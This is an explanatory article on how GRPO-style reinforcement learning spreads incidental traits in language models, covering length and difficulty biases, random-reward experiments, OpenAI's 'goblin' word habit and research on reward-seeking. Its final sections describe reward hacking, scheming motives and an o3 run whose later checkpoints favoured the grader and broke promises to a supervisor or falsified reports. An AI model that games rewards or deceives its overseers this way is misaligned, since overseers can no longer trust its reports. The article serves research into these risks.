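The controls are more informative. Reinforcing every answer equally hardly changed $\alpha$, so the shift does not come from simply training the model on its own text. Shuffling the advantages removed the movement towards thinking, so the shift depends on which answers get which weights. However, this result comes from a single random shuffle, which moved $\alpha$ in the opposite direction by nearly a third of the full effect. Repeating the shuffle many times would show how much $\alpha$ varies by chance.

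The test shows that GRPO's weighting pushes the original model towards thinking at the start of training, but not how fast the model will move in a full run. In the actual run, each training step divided its questions into four batches, so 15 steps made about 60 updates. At 0.0075 per update, $\alpha$ would have reached 0.45, but it reached only 0.13. Each real update used far fewer answers than the test did, so its direction was noisier, and Adam takes smaller steps when successive gradients point in different directions.

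The pressure towards thinking could also change direction as the model improves. Once the model solves most questions without much reflection, longer answers may no longer be more accurate than shorter ones. Repeating the test on later versions of the model, with answers sampled from each version, would show whether the pressure lasted. Zhu and colleagues could also select correct and wrong answers that resemble thinking equally closely. If the update still increased $\alpha$, the cause would have to be something about correct answers that the score does not measure.

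## Traits that spread without being favoured by the reward

When Zhu and colleagues randomly shuffled the advantages, the update still changed their model's tendency to think. A trait can therefore change during training even if it is uncorrelated with the reward. GRPO's formula gives some answers more weight than others for reasons unrelated to how well they did. In the small groups that GRPO samples, some traits are also more common in successful answers by chance.

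### Why wrong answers grow longer

The GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each rollout, so it divides every token's weight by the rollout's length. Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, pointed out that this treats long and short answers unequally. The table applies this division to the eight-rollout example, where correct answers had an advantage of +1.29 and wrong ones −0.77. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, so they are +0.625 and −0.375, and it divides each token's weight by a constant, here 1,000, instead of the rollout's length.

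| Answer | Length in tokens | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | −0.0077 | −0.000375 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.00077 | −0.000375 |
| Correct | 100 | +0.0129 | +0.000625 |
| Correct | 1,000 | +0.00129 | +0.000625 |

The REINFORCE formula gives every token the full advantage, however long the answer is. GRPO divides the advantage among the tokens, so their weights in a wrong answer add up to −0.77 whatever its length. Relative to REINFORCE, GRPO therefore penalises the long wrong answer ten times less than the short one.

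Suppose a model has made a mistake from which it won't recover. Its reward is 0 whether it stops after 100 tokens or rambles on for 1,000. But GRPO divides the penalty by the response's length, so the shorter response is penalised ten times as much per token, and training makes the model ramble more often. When the model is certain to be right, the same division makes its answers shorter. The two effects would cancel on average if length were unrelated to correctness. The bias therefore makes wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter, but does not by itself determine whether the average length rises.

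Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was no less accurate. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. But the standard deviation is the same for every answer in a group, so dividing by it could lengthen wrong answers only indirectly, by giving more weight to hard questions.

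*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with evidence from a form of supervised fine-tuning rather than GRPO. A model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained on correct answers alone. *R²PO* (2026) reports a small effect early in GRPO training. After 100 steps, the average length of wrong answers to 100 GSM8K test questions had risen from 281 to 295 tokens, while that of correct answers stayed at 212. This could also have happened because the model learned to solve some of the easier questions, and the ones it still got wrong needed longer answers.

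The bias disappears if all the answers in a group are equally long, so its size depends on how much the model's answers vary in length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that GRPO was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length, but stable on a model distilled from R1, whose answers varied less.

PPO has the same problem in practice. Its published objective does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

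Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may have contributed to the growth of R1-Zero's answers, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. They also found that the base model's answers contained "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, and that R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they included reflection. This last finding is hard to interpret, because a model may reflect more on harder questions. Longer answers also give a model more chances to switch languages, so the length bias could increase language mixing without acting on language.

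### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the group's standard deviation, which Liu and colleagues say causes a difficulty bias. Reinforcement learning methods often normalise advantages, usually over a whole batch, which changes every question's weight by the same factor. GRPO instead normalises each question separately, which changes how much questions count relative to one another.

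On very easy and very hard questions, only the rare answers, such as a single success among eight, get larger advantages than answers to questions the model solves half the time. *What Broke & Why* says this of all answers to such questions, but their average advantage, ignoring signs, is smaller. In a group of eight, it is 0.66 with one success and 1.00 with four. Without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, these averages would be 0.22 and 0.50, so the division narrows the relative difference between hard and middling questions but does not reverse it.

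Even so, it can reverse the direction in which a trait moves. Suppose the model's success rate is one in 16 on half the training questions and one in two on the other half. Mixed-language answers are correct 5 percentage points more often than other answers on the hard questions, and 6 points less often on the easier ones. Mixing then slightly lowers the average reward, and Dr. GRPO would make it rarer. But GRPO gives an accuracy gap on the hard questions about twice the weight of the same gap on the easier ones. The 5 points therefore count for about 10 and outweigh the 6, so mixing becomes more common.

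### Text that right and wrong answers share

Answers to the same question often begin in the same way. If all eight start with "Let's solve this step by step", the phrase cannot help to distinguish good answers from bad ones. With equal weights, the pushes on it would cancel, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that they need not cancel when the weights are unequal. The gradient for the shared tokens is proportional to

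$$W = \sum_i \omega_i \hat{A}_i,$$

where the sum runs over the answers that share the text and $\omega_i$ is the weight of answer $i$ apart from its advantage. In GRPO, this weight includes the division by length. If the three correct answers have 200 tokens each and the five wrong ones 400, then

$$W = 3 \times \frac{1.29}{200} - 5 \times \frac{0.77}{400} \approx +0.0097,$$

and the update makes the opening more likely. If the correct answers were the longer ones, $W$ would be about −0.0097 and the opening would become less likely.

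This bias does not necessarily favour one opening over another in the long run. If two openings lead to answers of the same length and accuracy, each gets the same average push whenever the model samples it, and the effects cancel for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does no harm. The bias becomes systematic when the openings lead to answers of different lengths. An opening gains if it tends to lead to short correct answers and long wrong ones, even if it is no more accurate than the alternative.

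Fontana and colleagues compare ten related methods. In their table, Dr. GRPO and DAPO weight all the answers in a group equally, so their updates to an opening shared by every answer cancel out until clipping begins.

Penalising a wrong answer can also affect correct answers that resemble it. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many odd primes are below 30. One wrong answer uses the right method and lists the primes correctly, but it omits 29 from the list of odd numbers and so arrives at 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of this answer, including the steps it shares with correct solutions.

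To measure the effect, Deng and colleagues sampled eight answers for each question, made a single GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model, and checked how much more probable the correct answers had become. For some questions, the probability of the correct answers rose very little. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, many correct answers became less probable. The gains were generally much larger when the researchers set the negative advantages to zero. For the worst-affected questions, the wrong answers were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format.

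This is consistent with the earlier result that moving away from wrong answers is, on average, the same as moving towards correct ones. That result concerns the total probability of all correct answers, and one correct solution can lose probability while others gain it. If a model can produce two equally good solutions and one resembles a common mistake, training can shift it towards the other. Whatever language or format that other solution happens to use will then become more common too.

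Deng and colleagues propose weakening the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that most lower the probability of correct ones. This raised average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO, depending on the model and the training data. The largest gain came almost entirely from about six questions in two small competition sets, while scores on MATH500 and an olympiad benchmark fell. Removing all negative advantages lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 1.3 points.

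### Random rewards and code-style reasoning

Researchers can remove any real link between a trait and the reward by making the reward random. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards*, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model. They gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. In other runs, they used rewards that varied in how much they depended on the correct answer. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of the MATH500 problems.

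| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Before training, 65 per cent of the model's answers contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it made up the output. After training with random rewards, the share rose to 95.6 per cent. The spread of code raised accuracy, since answers with code were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, against 28.0 per cent for answers without it. But random rewards could not favour code for being more accurate.

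If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had each stayed the same, the rise in code would have added about 10 points, or half the gain. Shao, Li and colleagues also made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which alone raised its accuracy by 15 points. When they instead rewarded correct answers, code first became more common and then gradually less so, as the model got better at solving problems in prose.

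Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the spread of code to clipping. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability average out to zero at the first update of a batch, but clipping can upset this balance at later ones. Once the probability has moved past an upper or lower limit, clipping blocks pushes that would move it further, leaving only pushes in the opposite direction. Common habits gain at the expense of rare ones because clipping can only help very common tokens, which can never reach the upper limit, but it holds back rare tokens that become more likely.

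When Shao, Li and colleagues switched off clipping in three ways, random rewards brought no reliable increase in the use of code or in accuracy over 650 steps. But the runs without clipping varied greatly with the random seed, and some improved by chance, so a few runs are not enough to establish whether clipping causes the gains. In the first version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they present the clipping bias as the explanation.

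This bias cannot have contributed much to language mixing in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ so high that clipping would rarely have applied.

Random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse. Most of these models never wrote code. A fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did so in 92 per cent, but both were less accurate with code than without it.

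### Disputes over the random-reward result

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers of this kind compare trained models with baselines that are too low, and that training should at least beat a good prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6 per cent of the MATH500 problems with Qwen's standard prompt template and 69.0 per cent with no template. Training with random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4 to 70.8 per cent, so much of the gain may just make up for an unsuitable prompt.

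*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to test problems the model had already seen in pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the model improved steadily only when correct answers earned the reward, and random rewards made training unstable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea, hypothesising that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

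*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) counters that the training questions in its random-reward experiments do not come from any source listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It acknowledges that earlier work found contamination in test sets such as MATH500, where memorised answers would inflate the score. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, and carries no information about which answers are right.

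The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Besides clipping and contamination, it lists the strength of the starting model as a third explanation. On that view, the clipping bias is too small to account for the gains, which also appear in some models outside the Qwen family.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on questions made of randomly chosen tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Training can apparently strengthen a behaviour that the prompt brings out, even when the question and the reward are meaningless.

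Most of this dispute is about accuracy. Contamination or a poor prompt could explain the higher scores, but code-style reasoning still became more common under a reward that did not depend on it. The version of *Spurious Rewards* published at the 2026 ICML conference recommends random-reward runs as a control, and they would also be useful for studying traits. If language mixing increased as much with random rewards as with real ones, selection for correct answers could not be the main cause.

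### Accidental correlations in small groups

Suppose again that four of eight answers mix languages and three of the eight are correct, but that language has no effect on correctness. Mixing still looks either helpful or harmful in every such group. Two of the three correct answers mix languages in 43 per cent of groups, and all three do in 7 per cent. In another 43 per cent, two of the three use a single language, and in the remaining 7 per cent all three do.

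The covariance between advantage and mixing is zero on average over many groups, but in any one group it varies. If a share $T$ of the $G$ answers has the trait, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{T(1-T)}{G-1}},$$

which is 0.19 here. That is larger than the covariance of 0.13 in the original worked example. Averaging over $n$ questions divides it by $\sqrt{n}$.

With 32 questions per update and the earlier step size of 0.1, chance typically moves the rate of mixing up or down by about 0.33 percentage points per update. If mixing raised accuracy by one point, selection would add only 0.05 points per update. But the total effect of selection grows in proportion to the number of updates, while that of chance grows only in proportion to its square root, so selection would overtake chance after about 40 updates. If mixing has no effect on accuracy, only chance changes the rate, typically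 moving it about 10 points in one direction or the other after 1,000 updates.

Biologists call this process genetic drift when it changes the frequency of a neutral gene in a small population. After an accidental increase, the next answers come from the updated model, and nothing in the reward reverses the change. Geodesic found that common actions in its toy policy tended to become more common at the expense of equally good rare ones, which can make an early accidental increase grow.

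In an experiment from October 2026, training runs that started from the same model ended far apart. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Alibaba's small chat model Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO for 600 steps. Most of the 2,400 prompts were questions about the model itself, for example about its feelings or the risks of AI. After each answer, the software prompted the model to choose a reward from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and used that number as the reward. In half of the 60 runs, the reward question also included a statement that the model was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself.

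All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each produced a somewhat different model. Some models claimed to have feelings, one kind professed love for the universe, and another wrote as a Party loyalist. Others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense or said their own answers deserved full marks. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After training, the identities given included Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

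Zhong describes the work as "mostly a toy project rather than a thorough scientific investigation" and did not test most of the design choices separately. Several of those choices would amplify the effects of chance. Each update used only four prompts and 16 answers to each, so accidental correlations were nearly three times as large as with R1-Zero's 32 questions. GRPO also magnifies small differences in rating, so a single 8 among fifteen 9s gets an advantage of −3.87.

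The personas probably did not spread by chance alone, because the model that wrote the answers also rated them, so training could change its ratings as well as its style. A run that drifted towards self-praise by chance might then have started to rate self-praise more highly, which would have reinforced it. To separate the effects of chance from those of the rater's preferences, Zhong could repeat the runs with an untrained copy of the model as the rater, or with random numbers as ratings. If the personas still differed as much with random ratings, the rater's preferences would not be needed to explain them.

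DeepSeek has described only one training run of R1-Zero, so repeated runs would also help to explain its language mixing. If the mixing spread by chance, it should become more common with some seeds and less common with others, whereas selection or a bias in the update rule should move most runs in the same direction.

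## OpenAI's goblins: a word habit traced to one reward

OpenAI studied a smaller habit than language mixing, its models' use of the word "goblin", by comparing rewards for answers to the same question with and without the word. DeepSeek did not publish such a comparison for mixed and unmixed answers. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, and traces the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's conversational styles.

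OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI gives no absolute rates and says the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time.

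Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to Gizmodo, some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation".

### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions to the model's prompt. The "Nerdy" instructions called for an enthusiastic, playful mentor who enjoyed the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. It produced about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

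The prompt could explain part of this concentration, since any model asked for playful language will tend to produce odd metaphors. But mentions also kept rising with each release. According to PC Gamer's reading of OpenAI's chart, mentions under Nerdy rose 3,881 per cent, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that training its models to follow personality instructions was responsible.

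### Comparing rewards within a task

To test this suspicion, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine outputs that its models had generated during reinforcement learning. The audit had three steps:

1. For each task, separate the outputs that contain "goblin" or "gremlin" from those that don't.
2. Compare the scores that each reward signal gave to the two sets. The difference is the uplift.
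3. Check whether the uplift is positive across many datasets.

The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the other signals. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, it gave higher scores to outputs with creature words.

Comparing outputs for the same task avoids an error that may have affected *Logic-RL*, whose puzzles differed in difficulty. If outputs for different tasks were compared, goblins might appear to raise the reward only because requests for fantasy stories led to both more goblins and higher scores for playfulness.

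GRPO makes the same kind of comparison within each group. Suppose that the Nerdy reward scores eight answers to one prompt, two of which mention a goblin:

| Answers | Scores | Mean score | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "goblin" | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 | +1.00 |
| Without "goblin" | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.33 |

The uplift is 0.2, and the standard deviation of all eight scores is 0.15. Replacing the accuracy gap with the uplift in the earlier formula gives a covariance between advantage and trait of 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.2/0.15 = 0.25. So when the uplift within a group is positive, GRPO's weighting favours the word.

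OpenAI does not name the algorithm it used, so it is unclear whether GRPO produced the goblins, though similar methods would also tend to reinforce incidental behaviours. If OpenAI added several rewards together, as DeepSeek did, another reward could have offset the uplift from this one.

The 76.2 per cent figure shows how often the reward favoured goblins across datasets, but not how strongly. OpenAI does not state the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more out of 21 would be positive about 1.3 per cent of the time. Picking the most striking of several reward signals makes a chance result more likely, but there was already reason to suspect this one because goblins were concentrated under Nerdy.

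### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, but goblins also appeared in responses without that prompt. To find out whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases.

We would expect this if training changed parameters that both conditions share. If an update adds an amount $c$ to the raw score for "goblin" under every prompt, a small probability $p$ becomes approximately $p\,e^c$. When $c$ is 1.4, the probability roughly quadruples, whether it starts at one in 1,000 under the Nerdy prompt or one in 100,000 under other prompts.

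However, any other training that favoured goblins under all prompts would produce the same pattern. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, with everything else unchanged, would test for this. If goblins still became more common in responses without the Nerdy prompt, something else would be contributing. OpenAI reports no such run, and describes its conclusion as what the evidence suggests when "taken together".

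The habit spread unevenly across ChatGPT's personalities. PC Gamer reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 737 per cent under Quirky and 265 per cent under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. The declines are consistent with the result from training, because the two released models differ in more than one reward, and training for Efficient and Professional may have discouraged metaphors. The pattern suggests that the habit spread most readily to styles that resembled Nerdy.

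In its research on inoculation prompting, Anthropic found that training a model with an explicit instruction to show a trait can limit the trait's spread to other prompts. The published part of the Nerdy prompt includes an instruction to be playful but does not mention creatures, which may be why the habit spread beyond that prompt.

Such a context-dependent habit is easy to miss. Shortly before OpenAI's explanation appeared, the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* described an attempt to elicit it by asking five GPT-5 models short questions, repeating each question ten times per model. Only two of the 50 answers about fantasy and adventure mentioned goblins, neither from GPT-5.5. The post presented this as evidence against an effect of training on human feedback. But if a model mentioned goblins in one answer in a hundred, a set of ten answers would include a mention less than 10 per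 cent of the time, and one-word replies leave no room for a metaphor. The post also quotes LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, which had plotted creature words across GPT models and confirmed the habit in its own traffic.

### The loop through supervised fine-tuning

A habit can also spread when a model's outputs are reused as training examples. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word. The word then becomes more common in rollouts, some of which are used for supervised fine-tuning, and this makes the model more likely to use the word again.

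OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that the habit extended to "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Reuse does not necessarily amplify a habit. If developers fine-tune a model on a representative sample of its own answers, its habits should stay about as common as before, apart from sampling noise. Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they gave every answer the same weight, which hardly changed their model's tendency to think. For the loop to add goblins, the examples must contain more of them than the model would otherwise produce. This can happen in several ways:

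- Developers keep only the highest-scoring answers, and the reward prefers answers with goblins.
- They use answers written under the Nerdy prompt as examples for ordinary prompts.
- They train a new model, which mentions goblins less often than the model that wrote the examples.

OpenAI does not say which of these happened. Each would also make the habit grow faster in later reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning raises the share of answers that mention a goblin from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a reward with the same preference for goblins will increase that share about ten times as fast.

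### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Nerdy responses had contained two thirds of all goblin mentions across ChatGPT, so the fall, which resulted from the retirement, doesn't show that the model had lost the habit. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out data containing them. Developers can also use these two remedies against other traits.

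GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, so the habit clearly no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. The increase could have come from the old reward, the fine-tuning data or both, and OpenAI's account does not separate their effects.

When employees noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reports that the instruction appeared in a document OpenAI had posted on GitHub. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extends the ban to all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The instruction suppresses the words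 without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins.

### A flawed reward and its side effects

The goblins differ from R1-Zero's language mixing because the reward itself favoured them. When a program only checks a final answer against a reference, the choice of metaphor does not affect the score. A reward for a playful personality requires a judgement of style, probably by another model, which can give higher scores to features its designers did not intend to reward.

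Soubki and colleagues distinguish trait hitchhiking from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what its designers wanted. Under the Nerdy prompt, the goblins would count as reward hacking if the word itself raised the score. They would count as trait hitchhiking if only playfulness raised it and the more playful answers happened to contain more goblins. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which favours reward hacking, but the audit is consistent with both.

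A simple test would be to replace the goblins in existing answers with equally playful images that involve no creatures, then score the answers again. A consistent fall in the score would show that the creatures mattered. OpenAI has not published such a test.

The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so the goblins that appeared without that prompt were a side effect. They resemble the refusals that Barzdukas and colleagues planted in Gemma, which spread because they came with a language that earned reward elsewhere. In OpenAI's case, nobody planted the link, and millions of people used the model.

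A judge can also pass on preferences that, unlike the one for goblins, have no obvious word to search for and so are much harder to spot. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which a judge passed hidden traits to the trained model through its scores. In one version, all eight pairs of training runs moved in the judge's direction.

### Similar habits in 2026

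Users have reported many other verbal habits, but none has been audited as thoroughly. Wilkins (Futurism, May 2026) reports that ChatGPT often tells Chinese users "I will catch you steadily", an offer of emotional support. The article quotes one explanation, that people don't know how to convey to a model that good phrasing stops being good after ten uses. A reward that scores each answer separately doesn't account for this repetition. A single mention of a goblin may improve an answer, and OpenAI calls one harmless or even charming, but the overuse becomes visible only across many conversations.

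In August, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reported that ChatGPT was swearing unprompted. The evidence was the writer's own chat, similar experiences among colleagues and two Reddit threads. That is too little to show that swearing had become more common, let alone why.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews complaints about newer models up to October. Users noticed strained metaphors and recurring vocabulary in Grok 4.7, and coined expressions and convoluted prose in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Others found that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote more clearly than its predecessor. Wu, Li and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models and point out that such reports cannot show which training mechanism is responsible.

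Wu and colleagues recommend measuring both how often an expression occurs and how often it is out of place. In OpenAI's data, for example, most mentions of frogs were legitimate, but a count of animal words alone would have treated them as part of the habit.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends earlier research on single words such as "delve" to a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a statement for emphasis. The earlier research was consistent with a role for preference training but did not establish one. The paper suggests that training on human preferences is probably the main reason language models overuse the figure. It calls this attribution inferential because it compares human writing with the output of trained models and does not include the base models. Adding the base models would show whether the figure became more common after pretraining. To find out whether a particular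 reward favoured the figure, developers would have to compare the scores of training outputs with and without it, as OpenAI did for goblins.

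## Reward-seeking and other side effects that bear on safety

Counting how often a model writes "goblin" is much easier than finding out why a model behaves as it does, but for safety the reason can matter more than the behaviour. One model may report its failures because it has learned to be honest, and another because it expects honesty to score well. The two behave alike until a lie would score better. Some researchers argue that training can select for motives like the second model's in the same way that it selects for verbal habits. So far, they have better evidence that such motives can grow during training than that selection causes the growth.

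### From habits to motives

The behavioural selection model extends the idea of selection to cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI model that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to reinforce it. Its final influence also depends on how likely it was at the start of training.

Consider a model that earns reward for passing tests on its code. At least three kinds of motive could lead it to the same high score:

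- It tries to get a high reward.
- It has some long-term goal and scores well so that it will be in a position to pursue that goal later, which researchers call scheming.
- It has many narrow drives, such as one to pass tests in coding tasks and another to sound friendly in conversation.

If all three produce the same answers, they receive the same advantages, so training doesn't reinforce one more than another. The outcome then depends on how common each was before training and how well each carries over to new tasks. A model that tries to do what its developers want may score slightly lower, because some tests are faulty and passing them still earns reward.

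We can label each rollout by whether its chain of thought reasons about the grader (the process that scores it). By the covariance formula, this trait, like any other trait of the text, will become more common if it accompanies higher advantage. Calling it a motive is a stronger claim, because it implies that the same reasoning will guide the model in situations unlike training, perhaps without appearing in the text. The formula can't establish that. The sparse autoencoder experiment by Soubki and colleagues can't either, because its method of tracking internal features doesn't depend on knowing what they mean.

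Reward-seeking is also distinct from reward hacking, though the two are easy to confuse, and a model can do either without the other. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines reward-seeking as reasoning about what would lead to high reward and acting accordingly. A simple game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a grader. A language model that considers cheating on a test, decides that the grader would probably notice, and solves the task properly is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

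### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A toy model known as the physics of RL describes when reward-seeking should spread. Puria (2026) summarises its assumptions in *Puria's Shortform*. Each motivation leads to behaviour with some expected reward. High reward strengthens the motivation and makes the AI better at the behaviour. Both effects carry over to other tasks to the extent that the tasks are similar.

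For a single task, let $q$ be the share of rollouts that reason about the grader, $a$ their average reward, and $b$ the average reward of the others. The expected reward is

$$J = q\,a + (1-q)\,b,$$

and, as with language mixing, $q$ grows at a rate proportional to $q(1-q)(a-b)$. But $a$ and $b$ also change, because the model improves at whatever it practises. While $q$ is small, the model mostly practises solving the task directly, so $b$ may catch up with $a$ before reward-seeking has become common.

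Suppose that one rollout in 1,000 includes reasoning about the grader, and that these rollouts succeed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the others. With the earlier step size of 0.1, reward-seeking levels off at about 0.3 per cent of rollouts if training closes this gap steadily over 50 updates.

If 500 updates are divided equally among ten tasks, the gap takes all 500 to close, and reward-seeking reaches about 96 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent after 500 updates on a single task. This assumes that the habit of reasoning about the grader carries over fully between tasks, while skill at solving one task directly doesn't help with another.

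The toy model's main prediction is that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Apollo Research and its co-authors, makes the same prediction. In simulations of the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the tasks had to be before it became dominant.

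The prediction depends heavily on which behaviours transfer between tasks. If direct problem-solving transferred as readily as reward-seeking, the gap in the example would close after 50 updates in total, however many tasks there were. Careful arithmetic and checking one's work also help with many tasks, so varied training should favour them too. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on few or many kinds of task, with the same compute, and compare how often they reason about the grader.

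### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in a real training run at OpenAI. They measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They changed those beliefs by fine-tuning the model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because a capable model may suspect a trap if the prompt states the grader's preference.

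Each measurement uses two copies of a model. For one copy, half of about 9,200 documents describe a grader that prefers a certain coding style, and the other half describe users who prefer the opposite. The second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is the share of answers written in style $f$, then

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{users prefer } f).$$

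A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferred style over the users'. The two preferences must conflict because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, and the documents never showed an AI model adopting either one.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other evaluations, it showed the version trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training rather than to the method, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

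They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of an o3 run that had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks but mixed on two of the other evaluations.

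The researchers also tested honesty. In one coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke most of its promises before it had read any documents, at a rate close to the later 87 per cent, so learning that the grader rewards task completion did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty largely stopped it from breaking promises. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

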